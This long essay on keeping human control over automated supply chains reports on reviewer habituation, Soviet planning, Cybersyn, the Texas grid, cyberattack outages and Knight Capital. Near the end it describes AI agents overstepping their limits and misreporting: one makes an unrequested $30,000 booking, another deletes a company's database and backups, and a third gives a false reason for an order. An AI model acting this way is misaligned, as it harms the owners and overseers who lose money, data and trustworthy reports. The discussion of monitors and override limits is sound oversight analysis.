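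Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar change among 400 repeat reviewers of code written by AI agents, who wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

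Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had learned that the agents were reliable would still have inspected the code as closely. This argument is weak, since better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. They had no direct measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that it may have improved. The approval rate was also below 40%, so reviewers were far from approving everything automatically. These reviewers were examining finished work, while Claude Code's users were answering requests that interrupted them.

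People relied too much on automation long before AI agents existed. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people monitored a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that usually warned of problems. When the aid gave no warning, its users missed 41% of the problems, while people without an aid missed 3%, according to the blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). This makes the 40 unflagged orders in the retailer's day more worrying, because even if a reviewer happened to see one, she could take the missing flag as a sign that it was fine.

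### How restricting overrides could wear away skill

If overrides usually lower profit, companies have a good reason to restrict them. Alibaba's buyers could once ignore the software's recommendations, but the company began exploring a system in which those recommendations are final (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Amazon took the milder step of requiring its buyers to justify their overrides.

A company that relies on short trials could restrict overrides too much. Suppose buyers make 1,000 overrides a year, which lose 10 each on average, but once every ten years an override prevents a mistake that would have cost 500,000. The overrides cost 10,000 and save 50,000 in an average year, so the company should keep them. But a two-week trial would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of including the rare mistake, so it would almost certainly make the overrides look like a waste of money.

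Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca give two examples of such mistakes in *Believing in Analytics*: pricing algorithms offered a textbook for $23 million, and software priced thousands of products at a penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Anybody who looked at these prices would have noticed the mistakes, but fixed price limits would also have caught them. They are therefore a weaker reason for human review than a mistake that looks reasonable on a screen, such as an ordinary-sized order placed with a supplier that is about to go bankrupt.

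Catching that kind of mistake takes skill, and people may lose skills they rarely use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people learned to do this through the routine work, so the better the automation works, the less practice they get. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots had little practice at flying by hand.

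One crash with several causes is not enough evidence to tell how quickly people lose their skills. Pilots also rehearse emergencies in simulators, while few companies would pay buyers to practise working for a month without their ordering software. The Zalando experiments were too short to detect any loss of skill. The merchants who beat the software on growing products were still free to use their judgement, and their successors might not do as well after five years of accepting the software's decisions.

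The process could reinforce itself, as with café managers who follow headquarters' instructions for years. Buyers who get less practice make worse overrides, which gives the company a reason to restrict them further. They could end up with the authority to intervene but no longer know when they should.

### Controlling rules, exceptions and samples

Supporters of automation reply that people can keep control without checking every decision, by setting the rules, dealing with the exceptions and auditing a sample of the rest.

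Companies already control a great deal through rules and targets. Zalando sets targets for revenue, profit and average discount in each country, and software then chooses discounts for about 900,000 articles to meet them (Gouttes, 2024, *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*). Other rules limit how much a price can change in a week. Such rules need not make the software worse. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, Alibaba's ordering network worked better with its textbook formula than with complete freedom, and spending caps reduced costs in the Beer Game.

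People may also pay more attention to broad decisions than to narrow ones. Claude Code's users refused 3% of requests for a single action but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed for a whole task. This supports asking a buyer to approve next month's purchasing plan instead of 50,000 order lines. It is weaker evidence that the buyer would notice a harmful plan. Users may have rejected plans as a matter of taste, and Anthropic did not insert harmful plans as a test.

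The case for reviewing only exceptions depends on how well software finds them. The non-profit Partnership on AI recommends automated monitoring that follows an agent's actions as they happen and either stops the agent or calls in a person. Its paper *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for more monitoring when an action has serious consequences, when it can't be undone, and when the agent can choose freely among many tools. A company could therefore let an agent place an order that can be cancelled the next day, but hold back a bank transfer or a binding contract for a shipload of coffee.

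Monitoring has to flag enough cases to catch failures without overwhelming the people who review them. If the retailer's software flagged 5% of order lines instead of 1%, it might catch 95% of the bad ones, so 10 would go out unseen instead of 40. But the ten reviewers would share 2,500 cases a day, with about 1 minute 40 seconds for each, so they would probably approve more of the bad orders they saw.

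The best evidence that software can find exceptions well comes from Anthropic's automated check. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study and missed 7% of the artificial attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes themselves. Purchases would also be harder to check, because a command that deletes a database is dangerous at almost any company, while an order for 9,000 umbrellas could be a mistake or a good decision.

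None of these studies tested control by sampling, but the retailer's figures show what it could do. If reviewers examined 100 randomly chosen unflagged orders each day, at five minutes each, the work would take slightly more than one person's working day. In a month of 20 working days they would check 2,000 orders and find one or two bad ones, which would barely reduce the number that go out. But if the flagging got worse and missed 160 bad orders a day instead of 40, they would find six or seven a month. The company would learn that its software was failing, though only after most of the bad orders had been sent.

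Reviewing samples could also keep people in practice. A buyer could decide what she would order before seeing the agent's choice, then compare the two. A manager could plant a few bad orders among the flagged cases, as Anthropic did with commands, to see how many the reviewers catch. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking the work of anyone who approves many cases in a row.

All of this costs money even in months when nothing goes wrong. A manager who judged the sampling by its results would see someone spend every day checking orders and find one or two mistakes a month, and might well cut the job.

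## Cases: production planned by computer in the Soviet Union, Chile and power grids

Soviet planning, Chile's Project Cybersyn and the software behind modern power grids are all attempts to direct production by calculation, but a computer works out who produces what only on the grids. Soviet planners often lacked the honest records that a retailer can use to check a sample of its agent's orders, because the managers who supplied the figures earned bonuses based on them.

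### Soviet targets and the people who reported on them

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, set priorities for the Soviet economy. Planners turned these into production quotas for each ministry and region, which divided them among factories, farms and offices. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2009), a study of Soviet archives, reports that factory quotas were usually set in rubles at fixed prices and farm quotas in weight or volume. A manager's pay and reputation depended on the ratio of output to quota.

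The quotas also had to fit together, since one factory's output was another's raw material. For each important product, planners drew up a material balance, a table with expected supply (output, imports and stocks) on one side and expected uses on the other. Suppose the expected supply of steel is 100 tons short. Planners can raise the steel target by 100 tons, but if each ton of steel takes 0.8 tons of coal, they need 80 more tons of coal. If each ton of coal takes 0.05 tons of steel, the mines need 4 more tons of steel, which take another 3.2 tons of coal.

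With two products, the corrections soon become negligible, and the totals settle at about 104 extra tons of steel and 83 of coal. With thousands of products, each correction required changes to many other tables, and planners working mostly by hand seldom had time to trace all the effects. Partly for this reason, they often closed a gap by telling a factory to manage with less or by cutting supplies to consumer industries, which had low priority.

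A computer could have finished the Soviet plan, but it would have used the same unreliable reports. On 31 August 1943, the director of a tank factory in Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, reported that he had met his August target, but the factory did not meet it until 15 September. At the end of September, the factory was 44% short of that month's target. The local party secretary responsible for the tank industry helped hide the shortfall and gave the director until 5 October to catch up. On 2 October the director claimed that he had met the target, and the minister awarded the factory third prize in a national competition. The factory did not finish the September tanks until 15 October.

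The tank factory's reports were false only about dates, but in December 1960 city leaders in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished although they had no floors, plaster, water or heating, and some had no roofs. Repairs to the homes completed in the previous two years had already cost 27 million rubles. The residents were furious, but the district party defended the officials responsible.

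In November 1960, officials in Ovruch, a district in Ukraine, gave local farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms were supposed to deliver in the spring. The state paid 680,000 rubles for them. By spring the farms had used the potatoes themselves, so they had to buy them back at the retail price, for 1.4 million rubles. Harrison explains that the accounts showed that the state had bought potatoes and sold them to the public, when none had left the farms.

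Harrison studied 59 court cases and 88 proven party investigations from 1943 to 1962. In the minority with enough detail, the typical false report hid a shortfall of 22% of the plan in the court cases and 16% in the party investigations. The sample includes only cases that investigators caught and chose to pursue, and Harrison infers that undetected cheating was widespread but mostly small.

Some Soviet factories neglected what their targets left out, much as the coffee company's buying agent neglected flavour. A contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, cites a book on Soviet planning that describes a factory in Tambov that avoided making better chemical equipment because the better models were lighter and its target was in tons. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained about heavy chandeliers, which factories made because their targets were also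 set by weight. In the most famous story about Soviet targets, a nail factory supposedly made only tiny nails when its target was a number, and only huge ones when the target became a weight. Contributors to the site found a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil* and a short item in *Newsweek* from 1957, but nothing to confirm that the factory existed.

Oversight did little to prevent this, because the overseers depended on the same numbers. Local party officials won promotion when the factories in their area met the plan, so they had a reason to help hide shortfalls. Their superiors found it hard to punish managers, who often had to break some rules to meet the plan. Even during a campaign against false reports in 1946 and 1947, courts in Russia, by far the largest Soviet republic, heard no more than 40 cases a month. A company that rewards its purchasing managers for their AI agent's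 score would give them a similar reason not to look too closely at how the agent achieves it.

### Why Moscow refused to pay for a national network

In 1962, the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed replacing the paper reports with a national computer network called OGAS. It would use ordinary telephone lines to connect a computer centre in Moscow to up to 200 centres in other cities and 20,000 local terminals. *The Soviet InterNyet*, from the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development, explains that the state would still decide by plan rather than by market price, but computer models would speed up its decisions.

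Anatoly Kitov, a colonel and computing specialist, had already suggested a similar idea, using the army's computers to work on economic problems in peacetime. It failed because the army refused to mix military and civilian work, according to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*.

In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole industries managed by "self-teaching computers". In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 computers in total, compared with 62,500 in the United States.

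Glushkov presented his plan to the Politburo on 1 October 1970, but the Politburo refused to fund the network. Historians mainly blame rivalry between departments. The Central Statistical Administration was in charge of the project, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw it as a threat to his own ministry. Some also think party leaders feared losing control of the economy. These explanations could both be true, since anyone who gained power by bargaining over the plan could lose that power if a computer calculated the plan. The next year's party congress approved only local systems.

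Each ministry then built its own system, which could not exchange data with the others, as Gerovitch (2015) describes in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*. The ministries kept their information and their power, and paperwork grew. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron. Gerovitch also reports that the number of documents in circulation rose from 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to 800 billion by the mid-1980s. The second figure is about eight documents a day for every citizen, so it may include items the first left out.

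The official label for these systems, ASU, was too broad to show what a particular system did. According to a declassified CIA report, it covered everything from simple bookkeeping to processing data for the whole economy.

The OGAS case shows that officials can stop a planning system that threatens them. The officials who stopped it were protecting their ministries, however, and Soviet shoppers had no say in the decision. Because nobody built OGAS, we cannot tell from it whether a computer could have planned the Soviet economy. The case also suggests that any shared planning system will meet resistance from organisations that gain from keeping information private. Amazon and Alibaba avoided much of this problem by automating decisions about stock they already owned.

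### Cybersyn's four parts

Chile's government attempted something smaller and much faster. Salvador Allende, a socialist elected president in 1970, brought all the major mining firms and 68 other important industries under state control by the end of 1971, and the state development corporation suddenly had to manage them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer there, asked Stafford Beer for help. Beer was a British consultant who applied cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things) to managing companies. Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2012) is the main history of what followed.

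Project Cybersyn had four parts. The first was a network of telex machines, which send typed messages. The government had 400 of them in storage, left over from the 1960s. Factories would telex production figures to Santiago, where staff would enter them into the only mainframe available to the project.

A program called Cyberstride then looked for unusual figures. Engineers had to study each factory beforehand to decide what to measure and what range was normal. If a cement works that usually made 100 tons a day reported 85, the drop could be a brief breakdown, a lasting loss of capacity or the start of a decline. Cyberstride estimated how likely each explanation was and revised its estimates as more figures arrived. Another day at 85, for example, would make a brief breakdown less likely.

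Beer wanted these warnings to replace long monthly and yearly reports, so that officials could concentrate on the factories in trouble. Flagging suspicious orders for review uses the same method. Cyberstride did not decide what a factory should make or where it should get its materials.

The third part was a simulator for testing long-term economic policies. The fourth was a hexagonal operations room, where officials could sit in fibreglass chairs and press buttons in the armrests to change the slides shown on the walls. Graphic designers drew the charts on the slides by hand. Photographs of the room made Cybersyn famous.

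By January 1973 the team had working prototypes of everything except the simulator, according to Medina. *Project Cybersyn* (2022), the statistician Cosma Shalizi's notes on Medina's book, gives a less favorable assessment. Cyberstride ran, but figures took so long to pass through the mainframe that its warnings came too late to be useful. Factory managers then had little reason to report promptly, which made the delays worse. Beer had described the system as a tool for real-time control, but each firm could send data only once a day, according to an account that the P2P Foundation quotes. Shalizi also finds no sign that any decision-maker used the simulator.

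### The October strike

The telex network was the simplest part of Cybersyn and the most useful. In October 1972, 40,000 truck owners went on strike against the government, refusing to carry food, fuel or raw materials and blocking roads. Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace and others for transport, industry, energy, health and the supply of goods. Telex machines, many of them already installed for Cybersyn, connected the centres.

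Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. In a shorter account, *Project Cybersyn*, Medina describes how officials used it to learn which roads were open, keep track of the trucks they still had and send fuel and materials where people needed them most. Members of the project and outsiders who used the network agreed that it helped the government survive until the strike ended on 2 November.

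Shalizi accepts that the network bought the government time but points out that neither Cyberstride nor the operations room played a part. He adds that telegrams would have worked too, and that the strike ended in a political compromise that brought generals into Allende's cabinet. Medina's history supports both points, so the strike is good evidence that fast communication between people with the authority to act is useful, but it provides almost no evidence about planning by computer.

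The strike also showed the limits of better information. Flores concluded that Cybersyn could do nothing about runaway inflation, the lack of foreign credit or the threat of violence. When the truck owners struck again in August 1973, officials could see which roads were open, but they could not stop attacks on the trucks that kept running. The army overthrew Allende on 11 September and ended the project.

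### Autonomy for workers or power for the centre

According to Beer, Allende had asked for a system that was "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". Beer tried to make the system decentralizing through its rules for warnings. When Cyberstride found a problem, the factory was supposed to hear first and have some time to solve it alone. Officials in Santiago would learn of the problem only if the factory didn't solve it in time.

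In practice, staff sent warnings to the factory, the central telex room and the project's director at the same time. The staff who saw the warnings worked in the same building as the officials who were supposed to wait for them, so the officials could learn of them early without anyone breaking into anything or changing the software. The factories' autonomy therefore depended on the centre choosing to ignore warnings it already knew about. A coffee company's headquarters would face the same temptation to step in early if it let regional buyers correct an agent's mistakes first but could see every warning itself.

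Beer also argued that workers should control the system. He thought they should design the models of their own factories because nobody knew a plant better than the people who worked in it. This is close to Hayek's point about local knowledge, though Beer drew a socialist conclusion from it. Medina describes how Beer pressed these ideas after the October strike. But engineers had done the modelling, and Shalizi concludes from Medina's book that ordinary workers took no part in it.

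The opposition saw Cybersyn as a tool of surveillance. In January 1973 the British *Observer* ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer", and the Chilean magazine *Qué Pasa* warned that the government was controlling people by computer. Medina calls the *Observer*'s account damaging and untrue. Cybersyn was certainly not running the country, since even its warnings about cement arrived late.

Both sides were arguing mostly about what Cybersyn might become. The warnings that staff sent straight to the centre are evidence for the critics, but they come from only a few months under a government in crisis. If Cybersyn had lasted longer, it might have given factories more protection or less. The software would not have determined which, because the same alert can help a factory or expose it, depending on who receives it and who may act on it.

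### How a power grid finds a schedule and a price

Electricity grids automate planning much further than Cybersyn did, because their software makes the production plan. Supply and demand have to match at every moment, so in many regions an operator collects offers from generators and calculates a new schedule every five minutes. Each offer states how much power a plant can produce and at what price. The software looks for the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading any power line.

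Take an invented grid that needs 900 megawatts (MW).

| Plant | Most it can produce | Offer per megawatt-hour | Cheapest schedule | Schedule if the line from the west carries only 600 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm, west | 300 MW | $0 | 300 MW | 300 MW |
| Gas plant, west | 500 MW | $30 | 500 MW | 300 MW |
| Gas plant, east | 400 MW | $60 | 100 MW | 300 MW |

In the cheapest schedule, one more megawatt would have to come from the eastern gas plant, so the price is $60. Every plant receives that price, including the wind farm that offered its power for free. The $60 is the shadow price of electricity, and the operator uses it to charge customers.

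Now suppose that all the customers are in the east and the line from the west can carry only 600 MW. The eastern plant has to produce 300 MW, and the total cost of the offers rises from $21,000 to $27,000 an hour. The price stays at $60 in the east but falls to $30 in the west, where the cheaper plant has spare capacity. Companies can see from the price difference where a new line or power station would be worth building.

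Nobody could approve each of 288 such schedules a day, so people control the system mainly by setting its rules in advance. They choose what the software minimises, who may make offers and how much spare capacity the grid must keep in case a large plant fails. Regulators also cap the price, partly because customers cannot easily go without electricity and a generator could otherwise demand almost anything in a shortage. In an emergency, the operator can order companies to cut off some customers, and regulators can change the rules.

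A rule that works on ordinary days can fail in an emergency. Suppose that demand in the invented grid rises to 1,300 MW, the line has no limit and the three plants together can produce only 1,200 MW. The operator cuts off 150 MW of customers to be safe. The software now has to meet a demand of only 1,150 MW, which leaves 50 MW to spare, so the price is $60 even though thousands of people have no power.

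### Texas in February 2021

During Winter Storm Uri, freezing weather and fuel shortages shut down power stations across Texas, and the grid operator, ERCOT, cut power to millions of people. Despite the severe shortage, ERCOT's software at times produced prices of about $1,200 per megawatt-hour, far below the state's cap of $9,000.

Texas has an "energy only" market, according to E&E News' *Court finds Texas was right to max out electricity prices*. Generators there are paid only for the power they sell, not for keeping plants ready, so they rely on very high prices during shortages. The Public Utility Commission, which oversees ERCOT, decided the price was wrong and ordered ERCOT to raise it to the cap. A second order stopped ERCOT from correcting past prices, according to the Texas Civil Justice League.

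RTO Insider's *Texas Supreme Court Rules for ERCOT, PUC During Uri* (2024) reported that the new price was more than 300 times the normal one. At that price, a day's power for a home that uses 50 kilowatt-hours costs $450 wholesale instead of about $1.50. Most households had fixed rates, so their suppliers had to absorb the cost, and several went bankrupt. Generators could also lose money if their plants failed and they had to buy the power they had promised to deliver. One generator, Luminant, sued and said it had lost about $1 billion.

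The commission hoped that a higher price would bring in more supply. A higher price could encourage factories to shut down and owners of working power stations to find more fuel, but it could not thaw frozen power stations. The market's independent monitor complained that ERCOT had kept the price at the cap for more than a day after it stopped cutting customers off. During that time, the order was no longer correcting the flaw that had justified it.

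In March 2023 an appeals court ruled against the commission, a decision that could have forced ERCOT to recalculate payments for most hours of the storm, according to *ERCOT Winter Storm Uri Repricing Decision from Third Court of Appeals* (Liebmann and Pitts, 2023). The Texas Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in June 2024. State law favours market prices, but the court held that keeping the grid running must sometimes come first and let the commission judge when, as the law firm Reed Smith explains. The commission could still recalculate the payments but did not have to. *Court Rejects Billion-Dollar Legal Challenge to PUC Rates During Winter Storm Uri* (Curriden, 2024) quotes the judges as saying that the grid had been close to a collapse that could have left the state dark "for weeks, maybe months."

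By then, The Dallas Express reported, every commissioner from the time of the storm had resigned or lost the job, and the state had lowered the cap to $5,000. Officials could intervene in time, overriding the system's price almost at once, but the consequences were much harder to undo. The companies that paid for the decision waited more than three years to learn whether it was legal.

### What other supply chains lack

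Power grids are strong evidence that people can let software plan production and keep control through rules, but electricity is unusually easy to plan. A megawatt-hour from a wind farm is as good as one from a gas plant, and a meter can count both. If a plant delivers less than agreed, the operator knows within seconds. Flats and coffee are harder to check. A Soviet official could declare a flat finished when it had no roof, and two sacks of coffee of the same weight can differ in ways that only a trained taster notices.

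A grid operator also knows most of the grid's physical limits, such as how much power each line can carry. The main thing it has to take on trust is the generators' offers, which regulators watch for signs that a company is holding back power to raise the price. A roaster's agent knows much less, and it cannot look inside an exporter's warehouse to check what is there.

Finally, grids have public rules. Texans could find out who had set the $9,000 price, companies could challenge it in court, and the state could lower the cap afterwards. Walmart sets its negotiating agent's targets and limits privately. A supplier may reject an offer or dispute a contract, but it can't ask a public body to change the agent's objective.

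Petrol, grain and space on container ships are easier to measure than coffee, so software could probably plan their distribution in a similar way if a regulator wrote the rules. Even then, someone would have to notice when the rules stopped making sense. In Texas, the commissioners knew $1,200 was the wrong price because much of the state had no electricity. A similar flaw in a purchasing agent might be harder to notice because its orders could look ordinary.

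## Cases: what happened when automated supply systems stopped or went wrong

In Texas, officials could correct the price while the grid's software kept running. Companies sometimes lose important software without warning and find out how well people can manage without it. These stoppages are the best evidence on reversibility, because few companies would switch off a working system as a test.

### Ten days by hand at Maersk

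On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware shut down computers at A.P. Moller-Maersk, the world's biggest container shipping line. The malware had spread through a Ukrainian accounting program, according to Claims Journal's *World’s Biggest Shipper Reports Cyberattack Cost up to $300M* (2017). Maersk kept control of its ships, but its systems for booking, terminal gates and cargo information failed, BTW Media reports. Nobody could easily look up what was in the containers or where they were going.

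After the NotPetya cyberattack disrupted Maersk's operations, staff used Twitter, WhatsApp and Post-It notes to get goods moving again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection* quotes the company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as saying that staff worked by hand for ten days. In that time Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications. The first important applications came back after about a week, so staff had some working software by the end.

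Maersk's volume fell by only about 20% after the NotPetya attack, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market* notes that Maersk's annual report put the loss at $250 million to $300 million.

Maersk probably coped so well partly because container shipping was old-fashioned. Fortune (2017) reported on the day of the attack that the industry had been slow to move its work online and that a huge amount of paperwork still slowed the handling of containers. Maersk wanted to automate this work to cut costs. But the paperwork meant that many employees still knew how to move a container without a computer.

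Maersk may also have been lucky. According to one journalist, a single disconnected machine in Ghana held the data the company needed to restart its core services, though BTW Media cautions that this is not an official finding. NotPetya also hit FedEx's courier business, TNT Express, which did worse. Its employees went back to manual work too, but customers still faced widespread delays a month later, according to Cyber Security Hub's *NotPetya Cyber Attack Costs Maersk At Least $200M*.

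### One software supplier, many shops

In November 2024, a ransomware attack (one that locks a company's files and demands payment) disrupted Blue Yonder, whose software many retailers use to run warehouses and schedule staff. Starbucks lost access to the program that scheduled baristas and recorded their hours at about 11,000 North American stores. Some stores wrote schedules on paper and calculated pay by hand, according to ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack*. Starbucks could process payroll again within five days but did not confirm that the scheduling program was back until 11 December, nearly three weeks after the attack. It said customers noticed no difference.

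Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, had a harder time, with fewer goods reaching its shops even after it switched its warehouses to a backup system. One supplier said chilled orders had been cancelled, and Morrisons expected that availability of some convenience and wholesale products could fall to 60%, according to TechRepublic's *Starbucks, Supermarkets Targeted in Ransomware Attack*. Matching a great many chilled products to shops before they spoil is harder to do by hand than planning a café's weekly shifts, which fit on a sheet of paper.

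The attack also affected BIC, which makes pens and razors, and Sainsbury's, another British supermarket chain. The total cost to Blue Yonder's customers is unknown.

### Empty shelves at Whole Foods

United Natural Foods Inc. (UNFI) buys groceries from 11,000 suppliers and delivers to 30,000 locations in North America. On 5 June 2025 it noticed an intruder in its computers and took its ordering platform offline, according to Twin Cities Business' *The UNFI Debacle*. Deliveries stopped the next day. Order fulfilment stopped for almost ten days, according to MIT researchers Rodríguez García and Ponce (2025), and shelves emptied at many Whole Foods shops.

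Managers could not call staff to tell them to stay at home, according to a source quoted in Claims Journal (2025). Some forklift drivers used pen and paper to prepare shipments for when UNFI could fill orders again. An organisation of co-operative grocers made special requests for top-selling products and called this "the best and only option". UNFI could therefore supply some popular goods by hand but not its full range.

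Online ordering returned on 16 June, and UNFI said it was broadly back to normal by 26 June. But Food Trade News' *Cyberattack Hit Could Cost As Much As $425 Million At UNFI* (2025) reports that several retailers said their service did not fully recover until July.

UNFI estimated in *United Natural Foods, Inc. Provides Business Update* that the attack would cut its sales by $350 million to $400 million and its net income by $50 million to $60 million, before insurance. The company normally sells about $87 million a day, so if most of the loss came in the three weeks to 26 June, it lost about a fifth of its normal sales in that period. It also spent $20 million on manual work and preventing spoilage, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

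Some grocers found other suppliers. Grocery Dive reports that the owner of Darlings, a small shop, bought from another grocery distributor and a restaurant supplier but could not get his usual range of organic products. He had little cold storage and had received no warning. Co-ops in New Hampshire and Vermont also turned to other distributors and local producers. One co-op told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that existing links with local farms reduced the disruption.

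A few weeks before the UNFI attack, hackers had disrupted the British retailer Marks & Spencer. Customers could not order from its website for more than six weeks and found less choice in its shops, according to Fortune (2025). Staff could not do the website's work by hand, so customers' fallback was to visit a shop, either Marks & Spencer's or a competitor's.

### How the stoppages compare

| | Did staff still know the manual procedure? | Could another supplier step in? | Did many firms share the failed system? |
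|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk | Mostly, because shipping still relied on paper | For new bookings, but not for containers stuck at its terminals | No, but the same malware hit many firms |
| Blue Yonder's customers | Yes for staff schedules, only partly for chilled food | Not quickly, since new warehouse software takes time to install | Yes |
| UNFI | Only for some popular products | Partly, with a narrower range | No, but thousands of shops relied on one wholesaler |
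| Marks & Spencer | No manual version of a website exists | Yes, shoppers could go elsewhere | No |

Some of these answers are inferences, because none of the companies has published a full account of its manual work. Still, it is fairly clear that manual work kept simple or familiar tasks going for a few weeks, and that other suppliers filled some of the gaps where they had goods to sell. In the Blue Yonder case, though, a supermarket's rivals could have the same problem on the same day.

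In every case, people attacked ordinary business software, and no AI system made a bad decision. The companies lost their records of what they had, where it was and who wanted it. AI agents need the same records, so similar attacks would stop them too.

Switching off an AI agent would be easier in one way, because the records would survive and staff could still look up the stock in each warehouse and the orders on their way. But the companies in these cases still employed people who knew how to do much of the work. If agents had been choosing suppliers and setting quantities for ten years, the staff would have little practice at making those decisions.

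Maersk could recover by reinstalling its software because the software had worked properly before the attack. Reinstalling an agent that had been buying the wrong things would bring back the problem. The company would need a different agent or would have to do without one until somebody fixed it, which could take much longer than the ten days Maersk needed.

### When software works faster than its owners

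A stoppage is at least obvious. At Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, the software kept running and did the wrong thing for 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock trading, investigated, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
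2. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept trading after the customers' orders were complete.

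Knight had received 212 small orders but made more than 4 million trades. This left it with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

Staff had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody had designed them as warnings, and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account as soon as trading began, but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

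Knight's staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Staff could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault, but they spent the time looking for the cause.

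An automatic limit would have worked much better than faster staff. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit could have stopped trading almost immediately. Regulations had required such limits for more than a year, and Knight had wrongly concluded in its own reviews that it complied.

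Most purchasing is slower and easier to undo than share trading, so Knight's experience applies more directly to actions that bind a company at once, such as paying an invoice or accepting a firm offer. With such actions, a person who starts looking for the cause after an alarm may be too late.

### Whether agents stay within their authority

Knight's router followed faulty code, but an AI agent can take an action nobody asked for even when its code works normally. Well-documented cases from 2026 of a company's purchasing or logistics agent doing this are hard to find. Their scarcity is weak evidence that such agents are reliable, because companies can often correct a bad order without telling anyone. The public cases mostly involve shoppers and programmers.

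*AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that bought 72 eggs for an investor who had given it a photo of his shopping list. When he asked why, the agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. The list had no such line, and the agent then admitted that it had no reason. A company that asked its purchasing agent to explain a strange order could also get a plausible but wrong answer.

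In a more expensive case, a customer's agent booked a $30,000 speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, which the customer could not afford. The story comes from Andrew Lee, founder of the automation company Tasklet, through CBS News and Realtid's *AI börjar shoppa loss*, so the details are limited. A spending cap would have prevented the Davos booking but probably not the egg purchase, which cost too little to reach it. A retailer whose agent added a few unwanted cartons to each of thousands of orders could lose a lot of money without any single order reaching the cap.

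Agents with access to a company's computers can do more damage. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the main database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes booking software for rental businesses. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, PocketOS's customers could not see their recent reservations. The company later restored part of the data. Its founder concluded that written instructions to an agent are only advice, and that the systems the agent uses must enforce the limits, as a payment system enforces a cap.

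AI can also disrupt a supply chain through code it helps write, even if it places no orders. At a meeting in March, Amazon's leaders said AI-assisted code changes were disrupting its main e-commerce business and promised to check such changes more closely, according to a second-hand report in Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Knight's losses also began with a badly installed code change.

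The problem persists in newer models. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

### Having an off switch and using it

Companies can usually switch off an agent that exceeds its authority. But Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system and still keep it running because it has no workable alternative. They offer no data, but this argument does not depend on their more extreme scenarios. It also applies to the supermarket manager whose shelves would be bare within two weeks without the system.

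A simple calculation shows how dependence changes her decision. Suppose that a faulty agent would cost the company 2 million a day, and that switching it off would cost 500,000 a day in lost profit. If only money matters, she should switch it off when

chance of a fault > cost of stopping ÷ cost of the fault = 500,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 25%.

| | Cost of stopping for a day | How sure she must be before stopping |
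|---|---|---|
| Staff practise working without the agent | 100,000 | 5% |
| Staff can manage, but badly | 500,000 | 25% |
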